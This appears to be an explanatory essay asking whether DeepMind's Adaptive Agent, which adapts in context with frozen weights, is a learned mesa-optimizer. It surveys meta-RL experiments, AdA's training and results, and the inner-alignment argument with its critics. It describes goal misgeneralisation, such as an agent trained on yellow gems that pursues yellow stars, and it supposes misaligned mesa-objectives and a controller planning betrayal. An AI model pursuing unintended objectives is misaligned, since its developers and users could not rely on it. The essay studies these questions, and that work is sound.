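# DeepMind's Adaptive Agent as Evidence of Learned In-Context Adaptation

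## Learning within an episode, and what counts as a learned optimizer

The Adaptive Agent (AdA) is a large neural network that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described in January 2023. It acts in small simulated 3D worlds and improves at unfamiliar tasks within minutes, over a few tries, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. Some people who study the risks of advanced AI argue that ordinary training tends to produce misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what its developers intended. They expect training to produce systems that are themselves optimizers, with their own objectives. AdA looks like an early example of such a system because it keeps improving after its training has stopped.

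Whether Adaptive Agent is a learned optimizer depends on two ideas from different fields. Machine-learning researchers worked out how a network can learn without any change to its weights, and AI safety researchers worked out a definition of a learned optimizer. A system can learn in this way without meeting that definition.

### Learning that happens in memory

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent to earn reward. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep RL, a neural network computes the policy, so changing the weights changes the policy. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected return, which is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over many runs. Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number no greater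 than 1 that discounts later rewards.

An agent often needs more information than its latest observation contains. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot cook in a stranger's kitchen, where the pots are in cabinets and the spices are on high shelves. The robot has to remember where it found them. In this situation, called partial observability, part of the state is hidden, so a good policy has to depend on the history of observations.

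Training the robot from scratch in every new kitchen would be slow and possibly dangerous. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains it across many kitchens, so that the trained agent gets better at each new one as it gains experience there. Beck and colleagues point out that this is another case of partial observability. The agent can't directly observe the task's identity, meaning which kitchen it is in and what earns reward there. It can find that out only from what it did and what happened next, so its observation at each step has to include the previous action and reward.

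In November 2016, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (*RL²*) and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (*Learning to reinforcement learn*) each published a memory-based version of the idea. Both groups used a recurrent network, whose memory is a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that it carries from each step to the next. At each step the network takes in the current observation (if the task has one), the last action and the last reward, and outputs an action and an updated memory. Duan and colleagues also gave the network a flag that marks the end of a try.

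Here, a trial is one attempt at a task, and an episode is a series of trials at the same task. (Duan and colleagues use the two words the other way round.) The environment resets after each trial, but the network's memory resets only when the episode ends and a new task begins. An ordinary RL algorithm, running outside this process, adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the episode. If the memory were reset after every trial, each trial would be a first attempt. Because the memory carries over, whatever the network records in the first trial can raise the reward in the second, so the outer training favours weights that record useful information and act on it. It also favours exploration, since what the network learns in a low-reward early trial can raise the reward in later ones.

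After training, the researchers freeze AdA's weights, so any improvement within an episode has to come from changes in its memory. This is in-context adaptation, which some other kinds of meta-RL don't use. In the gradient-based methods that Hoppmann and Scholz survey in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weights change on each new task, starting from values that let a few update steps improve performance substantially. AdA is memory-based, and *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes resetting the environment between trials without resetting the agent's memory.

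### Two levers

In a simple example, one of two levers always gives a reward of 1 and the other never gives a reward. The rewarding lever changes at random from episode to episode, and each episode lasts ten pulls.

A policy that ignores history earns 5 on average, because each of its ten pulls has an even chance of being the good lever, whichever lever it picks. The rule "stay if the last pull paid, otherwise switch" earns 9.5 on average. Its first pull is a guess, worth 0.5 on average, but the result shows which lever is good, so the rule collects 1 on each of the nine remaining pulls. No policy can do better on average, because the first pull is always a guess.

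Frozen weights can encode this rule, and an agent that follows it adapts by any ordinary standard, because its behaviour depends on what it has just learned and its average reward per pull doubles after the first try. But the rule is very simple. The agent checks whether the last pull gave a reward, then repeats or changes its action. It doesn't list the two levers, predict the reward from each and pick the better, so it has no plans to compare. It hardly uses its memory, since it receives its last action and reward as inputs.

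The memory is more useful when the levers are less reliable. Suppose the good lever pays three times in four and the bad one once in four, one of the settings on which Wang and colleagues trained their network. "Stay if paid, otherwise switch" now earns about 6.1 in ten pulls, because it leaves the good lever every time that lever fails to pay. A better policy keeps a running number, adding 1 for each result that favours the left lever (a payment from the left or no payment from the right) and subtracting 1 for each result that favours the right. It pulls left when the number is positive, pulls right when it is negative, and guesses when it is zero. This policy earns about 6.6, and it also works without comparing plans.

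The 2016 networks learned to do well on problems of this kind, called multi-armed bandits. With five levers of unknown reliability and ten pulls, Duan and colleagues' network earned an average total reward of 6.7, against 5.0 for random pulling and 6.6 for an approximation to the Gittins index, a method designed by hand for such problems. With fifty levers and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9, below the Gittins approximation's 463.7. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, it caught up. So the network could represent the better policy, but the outer RL algorithm had failed to find it.

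When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance, which shows that the adaptation depends on that input. They also built a visual task, based on a classic experiment with monkeys, that resembles choosing between the two reliable levers. Two unfamiliar images appear, and selecting one always earns a reward while selecting the other earns a penalty. The images' left and right positions vary at random between trials. The researchers tested the network on images they had kept out of training. The trained network chose the rewarded image from the second trial onwards, whichever image it had picked first, though only 43% of training runs with the best settings reached that level.

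In another of their tasks, the agent had to give up reward to get information. It had five pulls and eleven levers. Nine levers gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the last gave at most 1, but its exact reward indicated which lever gave 5. The trained network pulled the informative lever first and then the lever that gave 5 on every remaining pull. Because the informative lever was in the same place in every episode, a fixed habit of starting there could produce the same pulls without planning.

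### What makes a system an optimizer

AI safety researchers take their vocabulary for this from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, qualifies because it searches through possible weights for those that do well on a measure the programmers wrote down. So does a program that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best one.

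Training can, in principle, produce a network that is itself an optimizer. The training process is then called the base optimizer, and the network is called a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta", to mean one level below). The base objective is the criterion training uses to select among networks, which in RL is usually the expected return. The mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses to select among its own options. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

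Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but is not an optimizer, because its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do so.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why he doesn't define optimizers by their behaviour, even though behaviour is much easier to observe. A network that searches by an objective and one that runs on heuristics can behave identically throughout training and then differently in new situations, which is where the danger lies. One of the experiments by Wang and colleagues shows how hard it is to infer a network's mechanism from its behaviour. They used a two-stage choice task that neuroscientists use to distinguish planning from habit. The agent's first choice usually leads to one place and occasionally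 to another, and a reward may follow. If a reward follows an unusual transition, an agent acting on simple habit repeats its first choice, whereas an agent that reasons about the transitions switches, because the other choice is more likely to lead back to the reward. The trained network switched. By convention that counts as planning, but Wang and colleagues cautioned that the pattern has other interpretations. One possibility is that the network had learned a reflex to switch whenever a reward followed an unusual transition.

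### Searchers and controllers

The researcher Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, objected that people use the word "optimizer" for two different things. A selection process, or searcher, can try many candidates, get feedback on each and output the best. A controller gets only one path through the world, acting on what it senses without being able to undo its actions. A thermostat is a controller, and so is a plant, which achieves complicated things in a complicated environment with no apparent internal representation of a target. Demski's guided missile is a harder case. It may well contain a model of where its target is and a representation of its objective, yet compute its course from a formula without considering alternatives. It would then fail the 2019 definition because it doesn't search.

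A controller can contain a searcher. A chess program is a controller because it has to play one real game, move by move. It chooses each move by examining and scoring many possible moves, so it also contains a searcher, and the combination meets the definition. Tucker, Gleave and Garriga-Alonso describe search similarly in slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion.

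Internal search means generating options, evaluating them and selecting one before acting. The rule "stay if paid, otherwise switch" does not do this. It may try both levers, but only by actually pulling them, and each try uses up a pull. A lever-puller could search internally. The Gittins method computes a score for each lever and pulls the one with the highest, which is at least a small comparison of options. Duan and colleagues' network earned about as much as that method on short problems, but we can't tell from the totals whether it computed anything similar.

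### From learned optimizers to misalignment

Hubinger and colleagues split the problem of getting AI to do what its developers want into two parts. Outer alignment is the match between the developers' intention and the base objective. A firm that wants clean floors but rewards its robot for the weight of dust collected has an outer alignment problem. Inner alignment is the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective, so it applies only if there is a mesa-optimizer.

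An argument for misalignment by default needs two premises here. The first is that training produces optimizers, even when nobody set out to build one. The second is that their objectives differ from the one the developers intended.

For the first premise Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model. Suppose an environment comes in N varieties, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. A network that can do x bits of its own searching while it runs costs f(x) to build. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the network in advance, spread over all N varieties, while the network can direct its own search entirely at the variety in front of it. Each variety therefore receives

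(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Adding one more bit of run-time search is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than N bits to build. N grows as environments become more varied, so search becomes more useful. Memory should also help by letting a network store intermediate results and spread a computation over many steps.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It compares run-time search with separate tuning for every variety but, as the levers show, omits an adaptive rule that needs little computation and handles all the varieties. They also wrote that the conditions under which training finds mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood, and that without a precise definition of "optimizer", it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one. They did name the two 2016 meta-RL papers as the closest that existing research had come, a judgement that other researchers dispute.

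The second premise rests on the fact that training scores a network's behaviour, not its objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score in these mazes, so the reward doesn't favour either objective. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors, an agent that had learned to reach red things would navigate just as skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

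This may not carry over to an agent that receives its reward as an input, as the 2016 networks did, because such an agent can at least check which actions are rewarded. Jan Leike's *What is inner alignment?* describes a version of meta-RL without that check. The agent gets only observations while it acts, and the reward is used afterwards, when training updates the weights. With levers, each pull would show a picture instead of a reward, and the hidden reward would be a fixed function of the picture. To do well, the network has to learn an internal stand-in for that function. Leike defines inner misalignment as a mismatch, on the tasks the agent meets after training, between this stand-in and the reward that the developers wanted. Pictures unlike those in training could produce such a mismatch.

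Leike also cites a 2021 experiment by Koch, Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent in mazes where the goal was always a yellow gem, then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It consistently went for the star. This is good evidence that an agent can competently pursue a target nobody intended, but it isn't evidence of search, because a controller that steers towards yellow things would make the same choice. Demski allows that a powerful controller could be severely misaligned with no search inside it, but would not expect such a controller to plan a betrayal.

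## How the Adaptive Agent was trained and how well it adapts

Wrong Pair Disappears is a test task that DeepMind's researchers designed by hand. The player has to hold a black cube, but the world contains none at the start, so the player has to make one. The task runs in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D environment of cubes, spheres, pyramids and walls in three colours. The environment's laws differ from task to task. Each law, called a production rule, has a condition and a list of new objects that appear when the condition is met. For example, when a yellow sphere comes within a metre of a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube might appear.

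Wrong Pair Disappears has two production rules. One creates the black cube, and the other destroys the objects needed to create it, which leaves the player unable to make the cube until the next trial. AdA receives the goal and the number of rules, but not the rules' conditions or results. The terrain also blocks much of the view and has drops that the player can't climb back up.

When AdA gets only one or two trials, it tries different combinations of objects and reaches either the solution or the dead end. With more trials, it collects the right objects more quickly and combines them correctly. XLand gives reward for every moment the goal is satisfied, so making the cube sooner earns more. In the last of eight trials, AdA earns nearly as much as a copy that the researchers trained further on the test tasks.

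*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes AdA's early behaviour as "hypothesis-driven" exploration. AdA may not need to remember much, though, because each trial of a task starts from the same state, apart from the direction the agent faces. Once a pair of objects has worked, AdA can fetch the same pair from the same places.

### Tasks and inputs

A program generated AdA's training tasks. For a single-player task, it picked a goal at random, then added a chain of one to four production rules that the player must trigger to get the objects in the goal. It also added as many as ten distractor objects and dead-end rules, and chose at random which information to hide. The dead-end rules use up objects without producing anything useful, so they penalise an agent that triggers every rule it can.

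XLand 2.0 allows at least 10⁴⁰ tasks. The researchers generated a pool of 25 billion by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, where a game is a goal plus its production rules. They made sure no test task was in the training pool. Still, dead ends and hidden rules were a normal part of training, so the agent had practised on puzzles similar to Wrong Pair Disappears, though not on that puzzle itself.

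AdA acts about 7.5 times a second. At each step it receives a small colour image of what is in front of it, its last action, and whatever the task reveals about the production rules. Other inputs bear on whether AdA has an objective of its own:

- **The goal**, as a short code for a relation and two objects, such as "player holds black cube".
- **The reward** from the previous step.
- **The number of trials remaining**, along with the time left in the current trial and the time until the last one.

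AdA therefore doesn't have to work out what it is supposed to achieve. It has to work out how to achieve it.

### The training loop

Each training episode had between one and six trials of 10 to 40 seconds. Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much, so the researchers used a curriculum called prioritised level replay. It keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which AdA's predictions are poor. AdA trains on a task from the archive one time in five. Otherwise the program tries out a new task and adds it to the archive if AdA's prediction error on it is larger than the smallest error in the archive.

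The error at each step is |rₜ + γv̂ₜ₊₁ − v̂ₜ|, where v̂ is the network's estimate of the discounted reward still to come. The error is large when one step of experience changes that estimate a lot. The curriculum uses only the average error in the last trial, because large errors are expected in earlier trials, while AdA is still exploring. A large error in the last trial suggests that practice hasn't been enough.

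AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a version of the attention-based network behind most language models. Attention lets the network retrieve stored information from earlier steps instead of compressing everything into one hidden state. Each of the network's six layers can directly access 300 stored steps. Because the stored information already reflects earlier steps, the six layers together can in theory reach back 1,800 steps, or six of the longest trials, which last 300 steps each.

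The outer RL algorithm, Muesli, trains AdA to predict as well as to act. A small recurrent network takes the Transformer's output and predicts the reward, the value and the policy for the current step and the next four. Training reduces three sums, each running from i = 0 to i = 4:

- reward: Σ (r̂ᵢ − rₜ₊ᵢ)²
- value: Σ (v̂ᵢ − Gₜ₊ᵢ)²
- policy: Σ KL(π*ₜ₊ᵢ ‖ π̂ᵢ)

Here r is the reward AdA received, and G is an estimate of the value based on what happened next. π* is an improved version of AdA's current policy that gives more probability to actions with better estimated results, and KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. Learning to predict rewards doesn't by itself mean that AdA uses the predictions when it picks an action.

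For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned to match the action probabilities of a smaller network that the researchers had already trained, a method called distillation. AdA still chose its own actions, and the smaller network, called the teacher, supplied its action probabilities for the same situations.

The main single-player agent has 353 million weights, 169 million of them in the Transformer, and trained for 100 billion steps. Training the agent and its teacher took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and the agent was still improving at the end. AdA receives 7.5 observations per second, so if each training step is one observation, it trained for the equivalent of more than 400 years of play.

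### How well it adapts

The researchers tested the frozen agent on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator as the training tasks. They ran separate episodes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials and recorded the reward in the last trial of each. Success in an earlier trial doesn't count, so an agent can't raise this figure just by having more chances to get lucky. With more trials, AdA improved on over 80% of the tasks, and the largest gain came from the second trial. It also did as well on a single trial as an agent trained only on single-trial episodes.

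Rewards differ greatly between tasks, so the researchers divided the reward on each task by the best last-trial reward of a version of AdA that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on the test set. A score of 1 means the agent matched the fine-tuned version's best reward, which may be well short of the best possible play.

The researchers compared AdA with 100 human players on 30 hand-made single-player tasks, after the players had practised on 23 other tasks. People can't erase their memory between episodes, so each player saw each task in only one episode, with 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials. That gave about 19 players for each combination of task and episode length. Both AdA and the humans improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also compared scores after dividing them by the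 maximum for each group. The results support the claim that AdA improves over a similar number of trials to humans, but they are weaker evidence about which plays better.

Four of the hand-made tasks give especially clear evidence of adaptation. The website for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* explains that these "Same Signature" tasks look identical to AdA at the first step. They have the same world, objects, goal and number of hidden rules, so the agent can find out which task it is in only by acting. In one, the player only has to bring together two objects of the same colour, while another requires triggering three rules.

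AdA failed at Spacer Tool, a task that humans can solve. The player must bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the solution is to push them with a third object. AdA probably failed because such situations are extremely rare in its training tasks. The fine-tuned AdA failed too, and showing AdA an expert human's solution in the first trial didn't help. However, AdA solved a version of Small Workstation that the human players couldn't, likely because that version requires very precise control of the objects.

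In another task, AdA has to find a yellow cube down the right-hand path. Without a demonstration, it tends to take the left path for several trials and get no reward. It does better on a version of the task with a black cube on the left, so training may have given it a preference for black cubes or for going left. After a single demonstration, it reliably goes to the yellow cube. AdA can evidently use what a demonstration shows it, but it is slow to overcome its tendency to go left by exploring on its own.

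AdA also seems to make little use of the number of trials remaining. Its first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight, although an agent that planned ahead might accept a lower reward in the first of eight trials to learn how to score higher in later ones. The researchers suggest that AdA's behavior could be the best policy for XLand's tasks, or it could reflect a limitation of the training, which rewarded every trial and discounted later rewards.

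### What the adaptation depends on

The researchers trained Transformers of seven sizes, from 6 million to 265 million weights, for the same number of steps. Larger models scored higher, and size helped more when the agent had more trials, so it improved adaptation more than first-try performance. When the researchers held total computation equal, however, scores peaked at about 57 million Transformer weights. Larger models still scored higher when the researchers counted only the computation spent on updating weights and excluded the computation spent on acting.

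Longer memory also helped, even when the memory could in theory already hold the whole episode. Five trials last at most 1,500 steps, yet scores on five-trial episodes kept rising as the memory's theoretical reach grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps. The network apparently makes better use of steps it can look up directly than of information passed along through its layers. A plain recurrent network, similar to those used in the 2016 experiments, adapted poorly in XLand. Adding an attention mechanism to it recovered most of the Transformer's advantage.

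Task variety also mattered. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than same-sized agents trained on 200 million, and the gap was wider for the larger of two models. When the researchers replaced the varied terrain with a single empty room, increasing the Transformer's size beyond 42 million weights lowered the score.

The largest model needed distillation to do well. Without a teacher, a Transformer with 265 million weights did much worse than one with 23 million. When it trained with the smaller model's teacher for the first four billion steps, it clearly outperformed the smaller one. Increasing the model's size therefore helped only if the outer training got past an early stage in which, the researchers speculate, large networks learn bad internal representations.

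Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per setting, but the researchers trained one 76-million-weight version of AdA five times from different random starting points. The standard deviation of the median score was at most 0.04, and they report that the differences in their comparisons are much larger. This makes the large effects more credible, but it doesn't show that every architecture and size trains as consistently.

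### Beyond 13 trials

AdA trained on episodes of up to six trials. In tests, it kept improving for up to 13 trials, then stopped. It may have stopped because training had never rewarded it for using what it learned in trials beyond the sixth, or because its memory didn't reach back far enough.

To separate the effects of more training trials and longer memory, the researchers used a smaller agent with 23 million Transformer weights. They raised the maximum number of training trials from 6 to 24 and, in some runs, extended the memory fourfold to 7,200 steps by having a recurrent network summarise the recent past and storing only some of the summaries. More training trials improved later performance even with the old memory, but longer memory didn't help without more training trials. With both, the agent kept adapting in episodes of more than half an hour.

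The researchers infer from this that AdA draws on knowledge from many trials, not just a simple strategy based on the previous one. The inference is plausible, since such a strategy should gain little from a longer memory. But the evidence is indirect. With the original memory, the longest trials fill all 300 steps that a layer can look up directly, so some of the benefit of a longer memory could come from better access to the last trial. A more direct test would be to erase what the agent had stored about older trials while keeping the last one.

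Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) at the Australian National University ran tests of that sort on a different agent. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* describes their agent, a Transformer that keeps at most the 32 most recent steps and a short summary of everything earlier. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and then a door. When the researchers replaced its summary with one from a different room, the agent followed that room's layout on its next attempt. Clearing the summary removed its benefit. These tests show that the agent's choices depend on what it has stored from earlier attempts, while the experiments on AdA only suggest that this is true of AdA.

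Wang, Xue and colleagues also found that agents trained on 500-step tasks can fail when they run for longer. On a maze that stayed the same for 4,000 steps, their agent reached 26.6 goals in the last 500 steps and a plain recurrent network reached 19.1. A Transformer that kept its whole history reached 0.8, although it had beaten the recurrent network at the training length. So AdA's 13-trial ceiling seems to be an instance of a wider problem. Recurrent networks did poorly in XLand, but that doesn't hold for every task.

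### What later work confirms

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *XLand-MiniGrid* that other researchers couldn't repeat the AdA experiment because XLand isn't public. They built an open substitute that uses similar production rules on a flat grid and runs millions of steps per second. Their agent, a recurrent network trained with a standard RL algorithm, remained far from optimal on the hardest set of tasks even after a trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA had. It also did much worse on types of goal it hadn't seen in training.

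The agent lacked AdA's attention-based memory and its designers describe it as greatly simplified, so this result is not a failed replication. It is consistent with DeepMind's finding that experience alone doesn't make a plain recurrent network adapt well. It also draws attention to a gap in the main AdA tests, whose 1,000 tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), which used XLand-MiniGrid to test agents that set their own goals in training, notes that how the system defines those goals affects how hard it is to generalise to the benchmark's goals.

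*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that a little variety in training helped agents learn a series of new kinds of task, but a lot of it hindered them. Those agents were still being trained, so the result doesn't contradict the benefit of a larger task pool for AdA, which adapts with its weights frozen.

Other researchers have extended in-context adaptation to more varied tasks by training on recorded data. *Vintix II* (2026) used over 700 million steps from 209 tasks in ten domains and held out another 46 tasks for testing. An earlier agent in the same line of work adapted well on its training tasks but poorly on unseen ones, and *Vintix II* reports substantially better results on unseen tasks.

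Language models can also learn to adapt over repeated attempts. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a model with four billion weights on series of three attempts at the same task. After each failure, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and could read it during the next attempt. The table compares this model with the strongest of their models trained by ordinary RL on separate attempts. It gives the percentage of tasks each solved on the first attempt and within three attempts.

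| Task | Ordinary RL, first try | Ordinary RL, three tries | Meta-RL, first try | Meta-RL, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (simulated shopping) | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

Unlike AdA's last-trial score, the share of tasks solved within three tries can rise just because the agent tries something different each time, and the meta-RL model did behave more variably. But what it remembered also mattered. Given three tries at each Sokoban task, a version that kept only its written reflections solved 56.4%, compared with 34.8% for one that kept only the raw record of its attempts. The meta-RL model also did better on two types of household task that it hadn't trained on, solving 81.0% of one and 50.2% of the other, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary RL. *MAGE* (Yang,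 Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to settings with several agents and rewards only the final attempt, which removes the incentive to score early that may have limited AdA's exploration.

In another study, what looked like learning was mostly the effect of repeated attempts. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a language-model agent revised its stored notes after each failure and solved 53 of 87 tasks within four attempts. The same agent solved 51 when it retried with its original notes. The difference of 2.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

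*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a benchmark for adaptation to unfamiliar games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal, whereas AdA is told its goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans, and a player that needs twice as many gets only a quarter of the credit for a level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists five systems built on commercial frontier models, four of which score above 95% on the public games. It also lists three systems from a contest on a hidden set of games, where systems must run offline on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours. Those three score 16.5%, 1.2% and 0.9%. The contest excludes the commercial models, so these low scores are weak evidence of what those models could do on the hidden games.

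## The argument from adaptation to a learned optimizer, and its critics

AdA's improvement with frozen weights can serve as the first step in an argument that misaligned AI is likely. The full argument has six steps:

1. AdA's reward rises from trial to trial while its weights stay fixed.
2. Its network therefore carries out a learning procedure in its memory.
3. That procedure searches through options and scores them by an objective represented inside the network, so AdA is a mesa-optimizer.
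4. Nobody programmed the search, so training capable agents tends to produce mesa-optimizers.
5. A mesa-optimizer's objective will probably differ from the one its developers intended.
6. Training capable agents will therefore probably produce misaligned AI.

No major work on alignment seems to base this argument on AdA. A brief online commentary in February 2023 called AdA a powerful case of mesa-optimization, but offered no argument beyond the AdA paper's abstract. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, review the evidence that existing networks plan towards goals of their own. They discuss navigation agents, a car-racing agent and language models, but not AdA. Safety researchers developed the argument and the objections to it while debating earlier systems, so applying either to AdA is an inference.

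### The dispute over the 2016 networks

Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, helped develop Wang and colleagues' 2016 network. In 2018 the group proposed that the brain learns in a similar way, with dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex, which then runs a faster learning algorithm through its changing activity. In an interview, Botvinick said that this second algorithm emerged without anyone designing it, and that it required only a network with memory, an RL algorithm to train the weights, and a series of similar tasks. When a summary of the interview circulated among safety researchers in 2020, some took it as evidence that mesa-optimization is likely and hard to avoid.

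Others objected that basic RL theory already predicts the result, since any good policy depends on history when part of the state is hidden. On this view, a network that switches levers after a loss is responding to what it observes, just as a network that plays Pong responds to where the ball is.

The objection is about how far the evidence should move anyone's beliefs. By Bayes' rule,

odds of search after seeing adaptation = odds before × P(adapts | searches) / P(adapts | doesn't search).

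Suppose a network that searches would adapt to the levers 95% of the time, and one that doesn't would adapt 90% of the time. Someone who was initially 20% confident that the network searches should be about 21% confident after seeing it adapt. Success on simple tasks is weak evidence of search because simple rules can also solve them. Success on harder tasks could be stronger evidence if a network without search would probably fail at them.

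The 2019 definition of an optimizer leads to a similar conclusion, because it depends on what happens inside a network and the 2016 papers mostly report behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues remark that those papers came closest to producing mesa-optimizers. This is consistent with the conclusion, since a training method can be the most likely so far to produce a mesa-optimizer even if its results don't show that it has produced one.

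Some defenders of the argument pointed out that Duan and colleagues had also trained their network to find targets in unfamiliar mazes. It seemed hard to explain how the network could do so reliably without something like search. But mazes are a risky example, because keeping one hand on the wall leads out of many of them without a map or any comparison of routes.

### Learners that don't search

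A better reply keeps the second step of the argument but drops the third, the claim about search. A network that has learned a learning algorithm could be worrying even if it never compares plans because, unlike a thermostat, it could adapt to situations its developers hadn't foreseen. This conclusion is weaker but easier to defend.

It is also puzzling that training would produce a second learner inside the network, since the outer RL algorithm already learns from reward. One reason is that the outer algorithm can update the weights only after the agent has acted, so if acting well requires learning something during the episode, the network has to do that learning itself. This is only part of the explanation, because an RL algorithm could in principle update the weights after every step. Another reason is that small weight changes are a clumsy way to keep track of the current task, whereas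 memory can switch from "the left lever is good" to "the right lever is good" in a single step.

A participant in the 2020 debate used weather to show that the change from a network that applies a fixed fact to one that learns is gradual. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a network that predicts a second rainy day after the first has only learned a fact about the weather. If rain becomes more likely the longer it has rained, the network gives rain a higher probability after each rainy day it sees. This looks a little like learning, but the network is still applying one fixed fact. If the pattern itself keeps changing, so that rain sometimes alternates with sun and sometimes comes in long spells, the network has to work out the current pattern from recent days to predict well. At some point, a general learning procedure becomes simpler than a separate response to every pattern.

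There was a similar disagreement about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which did better at arithmetic after seeing a few examples. It had probably learned some arithmetic in training and used the examples only to recognise that the text called for arithmetic, though it may have learned arithmetic from the examples themselves. Similarly, when AdA solves a new puzzle, it could be working out unfamiliar rules or recognising which of the many kinds of puzzle from its training it is facing.

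### A test from before AdA

In October 2022, three months before the AdA paper, DeepMind published a method called Algorithm Distillation. The researchers ran an ordinary RL algorithm on many tasks and recorded the agents' behaviour as they learned. They then trained a Transformer to predict the next action in these records, using a context long enough to cover several attempts at a task. On new tasks, the Transformer improved from attempt to attempt with its weights frozen, and the researchers concluded that it had learned an RL algorithm.

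One of the paper's environments, Dark Room, is a 9-by-9 grid with a reward hidden at one square. Each of the 81 possible reward locations is a separate task. A critic of the paper pointed out that a very simple heuristic would work here: if an earlier attempt ended in reward, go back to where it ended, and otherwise wander. The heuristic also fits another of the paper's results, that a Transformer trained only on experts' records failed at new tasks. Because experts always reach the reward, that Transformer's training data contained no failed attempts, and so nothing to teach it to act differently after one.

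The critic also said it would be strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer if a network trained on Dark Room learned, in context, a different kind of task, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. A rule about returning to a square would be little help there.

There is a good case that AdA passes. The Dark Room heuristic can explain why it repeats a solution, but not how it finds one. In Wrong Pair Disappears, combining the wrong objects makes the goal unreachable until the next trial. An agent that does this gets no reward to return to, so it has to learn from the failure which combination to avoid. AdA also learned mainly from reward, not by copying records of other agents' progress.

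RL theory describes what a good policy would do on such tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that a memory-based agent with a small Transformer did only marginally better than a random heuristic on Alchemy, an earlier benchmark that inspired XLand's production rules.

AdA can also use a kind of experience it never had in training. In one experiment, a fine-tuned agent controlled the player for the first trial while AdA received the observations. On the typical hand-made task, AdA then scored higher than it did without the demonstration, regardless of the number of trials, but it didn't match the demonstrator. The researchers also trained a larger version of AdA on a mixture of single-player and cooperative tasks. When two copies played an unfamiliar task together, they learned over a few trials to divide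 the work. The only incentive for this in the reward was that both players had the same goal.

However, AdA was trained and tested only in XLand, so a held-out task can still be a new arrangement of familiar parts. The 30 hand-made tasks call for a wide range of behaviour, yet they use the same shapes, colours and kinds of rule as the training tasks. The larger agent's training also included cooperative tasks. When a hand-made task required something very rare in training, as Spacer Tool did, AdA failed. Human demonstrations helped a great deal on some tasks, but the researchers concluded that demonstrations couldn't overcome the limits of what AdA had trained on.

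A more elaborate heuristic might account for much of AdA's success. The agent could bring together untried pairs of objects, avoid any pair that vanished without producing anything useful, and repeat the quickest route it has found to a reward. With six objects, there are only 15 pairs to try. The agent would need to remember what each pair did, but it wouldn't need to imagine and compare plans. Chains of three or four rules are harder for this heuristic, because an object that looks useless may be an ingredient for something else. When the rules are visible, the agent could do better by working backwards from the goal, which is closer to planning. But a large network could also have learned the common chains as patterns, and we can't tell from AdA's scores which explanation is right.

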